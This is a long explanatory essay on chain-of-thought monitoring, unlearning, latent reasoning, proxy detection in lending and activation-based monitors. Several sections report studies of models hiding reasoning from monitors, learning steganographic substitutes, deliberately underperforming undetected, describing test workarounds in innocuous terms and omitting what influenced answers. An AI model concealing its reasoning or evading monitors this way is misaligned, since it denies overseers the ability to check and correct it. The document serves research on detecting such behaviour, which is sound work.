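Unlearning may be worth doing even if it can't prevent a model from reconstructing what was removed. A model that retains a fact can use it without stating it, but one that has lost the fact may have to derive it step by step. If the derivation is long enough, the model may have to write the steps in its chain of thought, where a monitor could detect them. Unlearning researchers have suggested combining unlearning with chain-of-thought monitoring for this reason.

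The idea is plausible for long derivations, because Korbak and colleagues expect these to pass through the written text. It is less promising for short ones. Deducing that Wyatt is Camila's child takes a single step, which a model might well perform in its activations. The model that identified Paris had already made the inference in training, so it had nothing left to derive when it was asked.

When the monitor finds the model deriving unlearned knowledge, the developer can block that answer, but this leaves the weights unchanged. If the developer instead penalises such derivations in training, the model may learn to encode its reasoning in a way the monitor misses.

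## How barred content can shape reasoning without being written down

Suppose a developer doesn't want pupils' guesses to influence an AI mathematics tutor. A pupil types in a problem and adds, "I think the answer is 1,020." The tutor answers 1,020, though it would have answered differently without the remark, and its chain of thought never mentions the guess. This could have happened in three ways.

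The tutor may have processed the guess in its activations and written little or nothing before answering, which is *unwritten reasoning*. Or it may have written a derivation that leads to 1,020 and presented the figure as the result of arithmetic, when the guess had determined which derivation it wrote. This is an *omitted influence*. In *encoded reasoning*, the tutor works with the guess in its CoT, but in words that a reader takes to mean something else or nothing.

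Only encoded reasoning involves a code, because it is the only case in which the text carries the barred content. With unwritten reasoning, even a reader with a perfect codebook would find none of that content in the CoT. With an omitted influence, the written steps may be in plain English and even correct, but they don't include the guess.

Encoded reasoning also resembles a proxy most closely, since permitted wording stands in for the forbidden content. Unwritten reasoning is more like residue in unlearning, because the barred content remains in the model and needs no substitute. An omitted influence doesn't need a proxy either, though a monitor may be able to use the written steps as a proxy for it. If the derivation leads to 960 and the tutor answers 1,020, the mismatch suggests that the answer came from something other than the written steps.

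*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang et al., 2026) makes a similar division. A monitor can fail because the CoT lacks the relevant information, which the paper calls a failure of faithfulness, or because the monitor can't interpret information that is present, a failure of legibility. Missing information is often harmless. A model doing long multiplication may leave out the step 2 × 2 = 4, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow the working.

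Davies and Bearman describe a borderline case in which a model needs to produce a chain of thought, but the words don't reflect the computation. Producing the text gives the model room to compute in its activations. This is closer to unwritten reasoning than to a code, because the words carry no message.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's suite of December 2025 has 13 evaluations in 24 environments. In each, one model performs a task and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. OpenAI uses three types of test:

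- *Intervention* tests change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
- *Process* tests use problems with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires certain theorems. Experts list the solutions in advance, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- *Outcome-property* tests ask the monitor to predict something that the researchers can check independently, such as whether a program cheats on its tests.

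The score, *g-mean²*, is the product of two rates, as *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper on the suite, explains:

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \mathrm{TPR} \times \mathrm{TNR}.$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of answers that depended on a hint that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate (TNR) is the share of other answers that it doesn't flag. A monitor with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags answers at random half the time scores 0.25.

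Intervention tests have an additional difficulty, because nobody can tell from a single answer whether the hint caused it. The researchers therefore run the same problem many times with and without the hint. Let $p_1$ and $p_0$ be the shares of answers that match the hint in the two conditions. The total effect is

$$TE = p_1 - p_0.$$

If the model picks the hinted option 80% of the time with the hint and 20% of the time without it, the total effect is 0.6. The score uses the ratio $TE/p_1$, which here is $0.6/0.8$, or three quarters. This is the share of hinted answers that the hint accounts for, assuming that it never drives the model away from that option.

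With only 30 runs in each condition, a hint that has no effect can appear to have one. If none of the hints had any effect, about half of the problems would still show a positive effect by chance, and the monitor would be penalized for failing to detect an influence that did not exist. To avoid this, Guan and colleagues use 60% of the runs to decide whether a problem counts, requiring an effect of more than 1.96 standard errors, and compute the score from the other 40%. Using the same runs for both would favor problems where chance had exaggerated the effect.

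The correction changed one result in a test of *sandbagging*, or deliberate underperformance. Late in a training run, the model had almost stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was checking ordinary mistakes for signs of intent. Before the correction, this looked like a fall in monitorability, which could have suggested that the model was learning to conceal its sandbagging.

### Reasoning length, model size and training

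In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final answers. OpenAI concluded that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. The worst result, with very low monitorability, was on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

Monitorability generally improved when models reasoned for longer. OpenAI also trained models of different sizes, the largest with about a hundred times the pretraining compute of the smallest. A small model that reasoned at length could be as capable as a larger one that reasoned briefly, and easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation needed to use the small model this way a *monitorability tax*. Since it trained each size only once, some of the differences between sizes may be due to chance. But the pattern makes sense,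 because a larger model does more computation for every token it writes and can leave more of its reasoning unwritten.

Follow-up questions recovered some of what the first CoT left out. OpenAI asked models, for example, whether they had used the hint meaningfully, and gave the monitor the new CoT. This helped most when the first CoT was short. It helped less when the monitor saw only the model's reply, so the models revealed more in their reasoning than in their replies to the user.

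*Reinforcement learning* (RL), which rewards a model for successful attempts at tasks, did little harm to monitorability in the two large training runs OpenAI examined. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then stayed about the same. OpenAI warned that much larger runs might give a different result.

### Ciphers and control over the CoT

To hide its reasoning in a code, a model must be able to reason in that code. *All Code, No Thought* (Guo, Sleight and Roger, ICLR 2026) tested this ability by prompting and training up to ten models to solve mathematics problems while reasoning in each of 28 ciphers. The models could reason well in some famous ciphers, but their accuracy often fell sharply in little-known ones, even when they could translate those ciphers into English. Models did better in ciphers that were more common in their training data.

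This was reassuring, because a monitor can learn to read most of the ciphers that models can reason in. However, the researchers chose those ciphers, and a model might develop its own substitutes during training. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (NeurIPS 2025), Skaf and colleagues found that models penalised for certain wording can learn to replace it.

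OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) studied a more general ability, *CoT controllability*, which is how well a model can change features of its CoT on request. The study paired more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks with instructions about the CoT, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. Success rates ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across the 13 models tested. The models often wrote in the CoT that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it.

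Larger models had somewhat better control, but control fell as models reasoned for longer. It also fell more than tenfold in one small open model during RL on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control only slightly. OpenAI also used software to search for prompts that would increase control, but those prompts worked poorly on new kinds of instruction.

A model that can't keep its CoT in lowercase when told to probably can't remove every trace of a plan from it either. But this infers how well models can hide things from how well they follow instructions. OpenAI would ideally test models that pursue bad aims of their own accord, and it called its tasks a practical substitute. It also said it didn't know why models had so little control over their CoT, or whether that would remain true.

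### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, had much more control. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on the same control tasks, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found rates of 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own test. Both models had less control over longer reasoning.

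In one task, OpenAI asked which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told the models to think about anything other than the question. Astra's CoT described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug near a window, and its answer was correct. Unwritten reasoning explains this more simply than a coded message does, because the question mainly requires recalling a name.

AISI also tested Astra on competition mathematics without a CoT. It measured the model's *time horizon*, the length of problem, in minutes of human work, that a model solves half the time. Astra's was 30.9 minutes and Sol's was 3.6. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score, but the difference is large. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without a CoT than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't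 write its working in the answer instead.

On the monitorability suite, Astra scored lower than Sol at most CoT lengths. Its CoTs were shorter, more often empty or nearly empty, and often left out evidence the monitor needed. In three of the tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer CoTs of equal length. This is only partly reassuring, because the model may write long CoTs mainly when it needs to, and it may not need them to use barred content.

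In two other tests, the gap remained even for long CoTs. In one of them, *Health Queries: Patient Opinion*, OpenAI's intervention changed Astra's answers, but the CoT omitted this influence and gave seemingly independent reasons instead. A longer CoT doesn't reveal the influence if the model uses the extra space to justify its answer in other terms.

Astra also used milder language than Sol in a test whose programming tasks can't be solved honestly. Sol tended to describe its workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described its own as ordinary code modularisation (dividing a program into parts). OpenAI doesn't think this was necessarily deliberate. Of OpenAI's findings about Astra's natural behaviour, this is the closest to a proxy in wording, since an acceptable phrase replaces an incriminating one. But it isn't encoded reasoning, because an attentive programmer can still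 tell what Astra did.

OpenAI also tested Astra with instructions to hide things. When told to underperform without being noticed, Astra usually got past a monitor that read only its chain of thought, whereas Sol almost never did. In one test, mentioning the monitor made Astra write less, although nobody had asked it to hide anything. In another, a similar notice made no clear difference. Monitors that also had access to Astra's actions did much better when those actions were conspicuous, but they were still unreliable at detecting deliberate underperformance, where the only visible action may be a wrong answer.

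To test for encoded reasoning, OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems as secret side tasks during ordinary programming work. It chose problems that take Astra 1,000 to 32,000 tokens to solve, so that unwritten reasoning would not be enough. Astra solved them, but a monitor with access to everything always detected the mathematics. OpenAI concluded that Astra can't hide reasoning of this length inside ordinary text.

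This is good evidence against one serious form of concealment, though it has limits. The monitor was looking for irrelevant mathematics, whereas a real monitor may not know what subject to look for. The test also measured what Astra could do when asked, not what a model might learn if training rewarded it for a private code over thousands of attempts. AISI found that Astra's raw reasoning was generally understandable but more compressed than Sol's, with more phrases of unclear meaning, some of which would probably make sense in context. Compression can make a CoT harder to read even if the model isn't concealing anything.

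Other developers have reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in the earlier Mythos Preview, with the prompt that worked best. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its past models, but said its CoT was still legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. It also judged that Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro at the same CoT length.

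That comparison may set a low standard. Cheng (2026) wrote in a forum post, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Gemini 3.1 Pro had stronger control than any current model, and that nobody had noticed because OpenAI's test did not exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro came out. If so, Astra was not the first model with a high degree of control, and the low scores of March 2026 gave too reassuring a picture of the field.

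### Reasoning in internal states

Astra still writes a CoT, even if it needs one less often. A model could also reason through many steps without producing text for any of them. To see how, consider what happens between two tokens. An ordinary transformer passes its activations through a stack of layers, uses the final state $h_t$ to choose a token $w_t$, and then reads that token back in as the next input:

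$$x_{t+1} = E(w_t), \qquad w_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t),$$

where $E$ turns a token into a list of numbers. In *latent* CoT, the model skips the token and feeds back the state itself, sometimes after a transformation $g$:

$$x_{t+1} = g(h_t).$$

A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Latent CoT passes hidden states instead of tokens from one step to the next, so it can carry more information, but it leaves no text for the monitor to read.

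A *looped transformer*, also called a *recurrent-depth* transformer, makes a smaller change. It passes the activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. A 40-layer model that loops three times does 120 layers of computation per token with no extra weights. It may still write a CoT, but it can do more computation between tokens.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov compared written and latent reasoning in models with about a billion parameters. On school mathematics, a model that answered immediately was right 25.5% of the time and one that wrote a CoT was right 61.9% of the time. Two latent models reached 55.5% and 56.1%, so they got most of the benefit of a CoT without writing one. On common-sense questions, the model that answered immediately did better than the one that wrote a CoT, so the need for written steps depends on the task.

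Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, trained models to rely on hints and tested whether monitors could detect this. Latent reasoning was not always harder to monitor. The task and the monitor's access to the model's internals mattered more. In mathematics, a monitor could often detect the hint from a written CoT because the steps didn't match the answer. This worked less well for common-sense questions, where many arguments can plausibly support the same answer. A probe on the activations was the most consistent monitor across tasks and types of model, which is encouraging for developers but doesn't help outsiders who see only text.

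These were small models, and latent reasoning has so far been less successful in larger ones. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, note that existing latent methods do worse than a written CoT above a billion parameters, and that the gap grows with size. They consider looping a natural way to close it. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025), a study of the looped model Huginn on arithmetic, found that extra loops brought only marginal gains and left it well short of models that write out their steps. The study also found little evidence of a human-readable chain of intermediate results in Huginn's internal states. Different decoding methods gave inconsistent results, so it's unclear whether Huginn lacked such a chain or the methods missed it.

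As of October 2026, Davies and Bearman had found no leading model confirmed to use latent reasoning. They note that developers may have a commercial reason to adopt it, because it could make models cheaper and more capable.

### Why Astra became harder to monitor

Two days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model used recurrent depth, which could make some of its reasoning invisible. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the response of Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". ("Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning in internal states.) *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) describes similar worries among other experts. It also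 includes an assurance from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company is committed to keeping its models' CoTs interpretable. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra uses recurrent depth.

The Chinese news site 华尔街见闻 (2026) reports in *万字详解GPT-6 Astra* that Pachocki also said the computational depth of current leading models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. A forum post, *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?*, uses this statement to guess that Astra has three or four loops. Huginn's developers trained it with up to 32 loops. If the guess is right, Astra is far from being able to think indefinitely without writing.

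A limit on depth per token might not limit the whole process, though. In an ordinary transformer, a layer can read only what lower layers stored for earlier tokens, so a result from the top can return to the bottom only through a written token. Some looped designs could let an early pass read what later passes stored for earlier tokens. The chain of reasoning could then grow with every token, even if the tokens were only filler. Whether this applies to Astra depends on design details that can't be inferred from the depth figure.

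The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka thinks the loops are blamed too much. Looping adds computation before the next token, but so do ordinary layers, so a larger model without loops would have the same effect. A more capable model also makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer tokens to correct them. GPT-5.6 Luna, which is smaller than Sol, needs about 80% more tokens to reach similar performance, but nobody has concluded from this that Sol is dangerously opaque.

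This argument explains Astra's shorter CoTs quite well. It doesn't explain the increase in control, because OpenAI compared CoTs of similar length and Astra's rate was still almost four times Sol's.

OpenAI points to training to explain the increase in control over the CoT, which rose during Astra's RL but had not risen during that of earlier models. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture changes did not cause the increase, and fairly confident that training put no significant direct pressure on the CoT. It was still investigating the cause when it released the model. It found that control rose along with the ability to work without a CoT, which could mean that one makes the other easier, since a model that doesn't need its CoT to solve a problem can fill it with unrelated text.

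Direct pressure on the CoT can itself do harm, as Baker and colleagues had already found. Google DeepMind analysed a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the reward could depend on the CoT. The share of cheating that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, according to the passage that Cheng quotes from the Gemini 4 Argon safety report. In a comparable run where the CoT was hidden from the reward, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. If OpenAI is right about Astra's training, direct pressure can't be the main reason for Astra's decline.

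In November 2026, OpenAI researchers published a broader study of causes, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026). It examined two indirect measures of monitorability, a model's ability to work without a CoT and its control over its CoT. The ability to work without a CoT improved with some architectural changes and with lower *perplexity*, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. Perplexity is $e^{L}$, where $L$ is the model's loss, so a perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. RL and training on text written by other models could increase control over the CoT.

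The competing explanations mostly concern different parts of the decline. General capability accounts for much of the unwritten reasoning, and architecture may add to it, while training better explains the control. OpenAI's denial about architecture concerns only control, so it doesn't conflict with the November finding that some architectures help models work without a CoT. It is still uncertain how much the reported loops contributed to Astra's 30.9 minutes. To measure that, OpenAI would need to compare Astra with a model trained the same way but without loops.

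Even if the loops contributed little, the problem will probably persist, because lower perplexity is a central aim of pretraining. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gathers evidence that models with lower perplexity reliably do more without written reasoning, and asks all leading developers to publish this relationship for their own models. Pachocki and colleagues caution that their two measures are imperfect, but they also expect CoT monitoring to become harder as models become more intelligent.

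## Testing whether the information can be recovered

If barred information has left traces in what a model still has, a tester may be able to recover it by training a predictor, called a probe. The tester starts with examples whose barred information they already know, such as applicants who have stated their race. They train the probe to predict that information from whatever the ban left in place, which could be the permitted input features, the model's activations or the text of its chain of thought. They then test the probe on new examples and compare its score with a baseline.

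A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. If 3% of applicants belong to a group, a probe that always answers "not a member" is right 97% of the time. For an unlearned model, a more useful baseline is a model that never saw the forget set. The image classifiers that had never seen the 500 unusual aeroplanes still recognised about half of them, so only a score above that level suggests that information from the forget set remains. For a CoT, the natural baseline is a monitor that sees the model's actions and answer but not its reasoning, because much of the information may be inferable from those alone.

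A probe that succeeds proves something, but a probe that fails proves very little. Let $X$ be the remaining material, $Z$ the barred information and $q(Z \mid X)$ the probability that the probe gives to the true value. For any probe,

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; H(Z) - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log q(Z \mid X)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the loss of the best guess without $X$, minus the probe's loss. If half of all applicants belong to a group, the best guess without $X$ has a loss of 1 bit. A probe with a loss of 0.7 bits on a large set of new examples then shows that $X$ contains at least 0.3 bits about the group. A probe with a loss of 1 bit gives a lower bound of zero, which is true of any $X$.

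### Input features

Lenders usually check features one at a time, giving each a single score for its association with a group. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026) proposes checking each feature's most revealing values instead. Sharma works for Upstart, an AI lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods.

The *distributional proxy test* divides a feature's values into regions. A region can be one category, such as a country of birth, or a tenth of the records in order of size. The tester computes the share of group members in each region $R$ and flags the feature if the highest share reaches a threshold:

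$$\max_R P(Z=1 \mid X \in R) \ge T.$$

One threshold for every group would be unfair to small groups, since a region has to be far more revealing to reach 95% for a rare group than for a common one. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of the evidence. Let $p$ be the group's base rate, its share of the whole population, and let $B$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a member is than a non-member to fall in the region. By Bayes' rule, the odds of membership in the region are $B$ times the odds in the population, $p/(1-p)$. Converting those odds into a probability gives

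$$T = \frac{Bp}{1-p+Bp}.$$

With $B = 19$ and a base rate of 50%, the threshold is 9.5/10, or 95%. With a base rate of 3%, it is 0.57/1.54, or 37%. Most people in a region that just reaches 37% do not belong to the rare group, but being in that region is as strong evidence of membership as being in a 95% region is for the group with a 50% base rate. A fixed threshold of 95% would require a likelihood ratio of about 614 for the rare group, but only 4.75 for a group that makes up 80% of the population.

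The tester also has to choose a minimum region size. Some region always consists entirely of group members if each region contains one person, while a single region containing everybody has a share of group members equal to the base rate. Even with sensible regions, the highest of several noisy shares tends to be too high, so Sharma recommends comparing the threshold with the lower end of a confidence interval.

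Mutual information misses small pockets of group members because it averages what each value reveals, weighted by the share of people who have that value. A value that only 1% of people have therefore adds little, however revealing it is. Sharma demonstrates this with artificial data in which 20% of people belong to a group. In one feature, 1% of people had a rare value, and 92% of those people were members. Another feature rose gently with membership, and even its most revealing tenth contained only 31% members. Both features had a mutual information of 0.014, so a lender who sets a limit on mutual information must flag both or neither.

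The effect also appears in the 1994 census data. Birth in the United States has higher mutual information with being Asian or Pacific Islander than birth in China, India or Vietnam does. Being born in the United States is weak evidence of any individual's race, but it applies to most people in the data. The distributional test flags the three Asian countries instead. It also flags "husband" for men and "wife" for women, whereas the relationship column has the same mutual information with being male as with being female.

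The result depends heavily on $B$, and statistics can't determine what $B$ should be. In census data from California, Sharma tested whether education revealed that someone had given their race as "some other race", as 11.7% of people had. With $B = 3$, the threshold is 28%, and the test flagged education because about 29% of people without a high-school diploma belonged to this group. With $B = 19$, the threshold would have been 72% and education would have passed easily. Sharma suggests that lenders choose $B$ by looking at features reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores. That would make decisions consistent, but it wouldn't show whether the reviewers were right to accept those features.

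### Adjusting a flagged feature

A lender that finds a proxy usually deletes it and loses whatever else it predicts. Sharma's *feature adjuster* tries to keep the useful part. Let $x_p$ be an applicant's value for the flagged feature and $x_o$ their other features. The adjuster is a model $g$ that computes a correction from the other features:

$$x_{\text{adj}} = x_p + g(x_o).$$

Training rewards the adjuster $g$ for lowering the highest share of group members in any region and penalises large corrections. Training requires group labels, but the trained adjuster works without them. The lender's model receives $x_{\text{adj}}$ in place of $x_p$.

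In the California data, one version lowered the highest share from 29% to 16%, while education kept 77% of its contribution to the accuracy of income predictions. Blurring education with random noise worked much worse, because enough noise to lower the share to just 26% removed about nine tenths of that contribution.

After the adjustment, the file as a whole has the same mutual information with the group as before, even though no single column now stands out. The lender's model also takes $x_o$ as an input, and $g$ is a fixed function of $x_o$, so the original value can be recovered as $x_{\text{adj}} - g(x_o)$. A model flexible enough to learn $g$ could undo the correction.

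Sharma states that the framework covers only simple proxies, and that several features can each pass the test but together reveal the group. The ten habits discussed earlier would each pass at $B = 19$, but all ten together are stronger evidence than that threshold allows. To find such combinations, a lender has to train a probe on all the features at once. Sharma instead relies on separate tests for disparate impact, which measure the outcomes for each group.

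### Activations and linear erasure

To test activations, the tester records the numbers at some layer while the model processes labelled examples, then trains a probe to predict the labels from those numbers. The most common choice is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results. A linear probe takes little compute to train and is hard to overfit, but it would fail to recover group membership in the example of the two coin tosses, where a person belongs to the group exactly when the tosses differ.

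*LEACE* (2023) introduced an erasure method that provably defeats every linear probe. It uses the idea of *guardedness*: activations are guarded against a family of probes if no member of the family predicts $Z$ better than a constant guess does. For linear probes, it is enough that every group has the same average activation $\mu$. To see why, take a linear probe with the score $w \cdot x + b$ and any convex loss $\ell$, such as the log loss used above. The average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so for each group $z$,

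$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(w \cdot X + b,\, z) \mid Z = z\big] \;\ge\; \ell(w \cdot \mu + b,\, z).$$

The right-hand side is the loss from ignoring the activations and giving everyone the score $w \cdot \mu + b$. So for every linear probe, some constant guess does at least as well.

LEACE makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The method replaces $x$ with

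$$x - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(x - \mu).$$

It first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction ($\Sigma^{-1/2}$). It then finds the component along the direction in which the groups' averages differ ($P$), undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original activations. With two groups, it removes at most one direction out of hundreds or thousands.

A non-linear probe can sometimes recover all of the erased information. Suppose that, after erasure, one number is always 0 for non-members. For members, it is −1 in 90% of cases and +9 in the other 10%. Both averages are 0, so the proof applies, but a non-linear probe that checks whether the number differs from 0 identifies every member. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar two-dimensional example, in which a curved boundary still separates the groups after LEACE.

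The proof also covers only certain ways of scoring a linear probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still reveal membership through how it ranks people, even when the groups' averages are equal. In the small example, ranking people from the lowest number to the highest puts a random member ahead of a random non-member 90% of the time, an AUC of 0.9. The paper also distinguishes erasure over a whole population from erasure among people with the same outcome. Suppose members who repay their loans score +1 and non-members who repay score −1, with the signs reversed for people who default. If half of each group repays, the overall averages are equal, but a linear probe trained only on people who repay always identifies their group correctly.

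The model itself could also recover linearly erased information, because its later layers are nonlinear and could make the information linearly readable again. For this reason, *LEACE* also describes *concept scrubbing*, which repeats the erasure at each layer. The paper argues that a model can't use information that a family of probes can't find, as long as the family is expressive enough compared with the model. Linear probes are much less expressive than a deep network, so their failure to find the information doesn't guarantee that the network can't use it. Linear erasure may still work well in practice, since networks often seem to encode features as directions.

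### Written reasoning

The reader of a chain of thought is usually a language model prompted for the task, so it may need no further training. The tester still needs labelled examples to score it. OpenAI's monitorability suite is a recovery test of this kind, and its baseline is the performance of monitors that saw only actions and answers.

A monitor can score well without finding any trace of the barred information. For example, if models rely on hints mainly when problems are hard, and also write longer chains of thought for hard problems, a monitor could learn to flag the long ones. Testers can check for this by comparing chains of thought of similar length on problems of similar difficulty.

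A negative result also rules out less for text than for a fixed table of features. An auditor can try increasingly flexible probes on the table, but text might contain a code that requires a particular key, and a more capable reader without the key might do no better.

### The auditor's problem

All these tests need labels for the information the model is barred from using. Regulation B generally keeps American lenders from collecting data on race, so auditors often *impute* it, or estimate it with a method such as BISG. Federal regulators relied on imputed race in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and insurance regulators in Colorado and New York have since considered similar methods.

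*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) studies what happens when an auditor puts imputed race into a regression as though it were actual race. Each imputed group contains some people from other groups, so its coefficient becomes a mixture of several groups' true averages. Suppose white customers pay 1,000 dollars on average and black customers pay 1,100. If 80% of the people labelled black are black, and 5% of the people labelled white are black, the averages for the two labelled groups are 1,080 and 1,005 dollars. The auditor therefore measures a gap of 75 dollars when the true gap is 100.

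This calculation assumes that mislabelled people pay the same as others of their race. Often they don't, because BISG and insurers both use location. A white customer in a mostly black neighbourhood is more likely to be mislabelled, and prices there may be higher for everybody. If the white customers labelled black pay 1,250 dollars on average, and black customers still pay 1,100, the average for people labelled black rises to 1,130, which makes the measured gap larger than the true one.

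Xin and colleagues found both mechanisms in a North Carolina dataset that links voters' self-reported race to the car-insurance premiums for their zip codes. Errors in imputed race varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of each zip code, and still correlated with prices after the usual statistical controls. An audit based on imputed race could therefore understate or overstate the disparity, even if the imputation is highly accurate overall, because the result depends on which people it mislabels.

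Imputed labels also weaken Sharma's test. Suppose an estimator gives members of a group an average score of 0.9 and non-members 0.1. In a region where 95% of people are members, the average score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. With a base rate of 50% and $B = 19$, the threshold is 95%, so the region should just reach it but appears to fall well short. Sharma suggests lowering the threshold to 86% in this case. To do this, the lender needs to know the true group of some people, so that it can measure how the estimator scores members and non-members.

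The correction fails if the feature being tested is also an input to the estimator. For example, BISG estimates race partly from location, so an auditor who uses it to test whether zip codes reveal race is comparing zip codes with labels that already depend on location.

A simple way to correct a model when people's groups are unknown is to impute each person's group and then apply the correction designed for known groups. Generali Lince and colleagues report that this generally fails to equalise predictions, and in their illustration the original gap between the groups remained.

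### Labels for forgotten facts and hidden influences

In unlearning, the labels are the forgotten material itself. If somebody asks a company to delete their records, the company needs those records to check that its model no longer contains them. A developer training a probe for facts also needs many of them, to train it on some and test it on others. With only one fact, a probe that gives the right answer may have learned it from its own training.

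The best baseline would be a model retrained without the forgotten records, but it usually doesn't exist because unlearning is meant to avoid retraining. Xu and Strohmer argue that this makes many unlearning methods hard to audit, since their guarantees refer to that missing model. They propose a criterion that an auditor can check with only the released model and the original dataset. However, the original dataset includes the forgotten records, so somebody must still keep a copy of them.

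Researchers can look for suppressed knowledge without training a probe on labelled facts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined individual *neurons*, units that each add a fixed pattern to a model's activations when they switch on. They chose neurons by which passages switched them on and what they contributed to the output. In public models that had undergone unlearning, these neurons helped show that most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, which agrees with the relearning experiments. The neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

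In chain-of-thought monitoring, the missing label is a record of what the model relied on. Researchers can test whether it relied on a planted hint by running the same problem with and without the hint. A company whose model is answering real users usually has no second run to compare, and users don't mark which parts of their messages shouldn't influence the answer.

### Monitors that read activations

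Activation probes have become more important for monitoring because models now do more reasoning without writing it down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team now wants to improve and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

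An ordinary probe detects only the information its trainer chose to look for. The *J++ lens*, a newer tool described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, is more open-ended. It uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents there. They fitted the map separately to clusters of activations and learned to discard the clusters that gave poor readouts. In preliminary tests, the lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than an earlier version. But because the map is linear, it may miss concepts the model encodes in a more complicated way.

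*Natural language autoencoders* translate activations into sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, $V$, turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other, $W$, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt version, which we can write as

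$$\lVert h - W(V(h)) \rVert^2.$$

A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. This training uses no human labels, but the descriptions still included traits of the user, such as gender or occupation, that a reader could infer from the conversation. A tool built to study a model's reasoning can therefore also find the information that worries fairness researchers. In pre-release tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions also showed cases where the model had registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it.

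The training doesn't directly reward the descriptions for being true, or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code that rebuilds the activation well but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. Such checks require labels again, but only for the findings someone wants to confirm.

Failures to find something are still hard to interpret. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to show that a model is misaligned, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). Failed probes have the same weakness, but it is more serious here because nobody has a list of everything that a model might represent.

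Rare behaviour creates a further difficulty, which Sharma's formula describes well. Suppose that a monitor flags 90% of the conversations in which a model cheats and 1% of the others, so that $B = 90$. If the model cheats in one conversation out of 10,000, the probability that a flagged conversation involves cheating is

$$\frac{90 \times 0.0001}{0.9999 + 90 \times 0.0001} \approx 0.9\%.$$

More than 99 in 100 of the monitor's flags would be false alarms, even though it would look excellent in a test where half the conversations involved cheating. It can still be useful for choosing which conversations to examine more closely.

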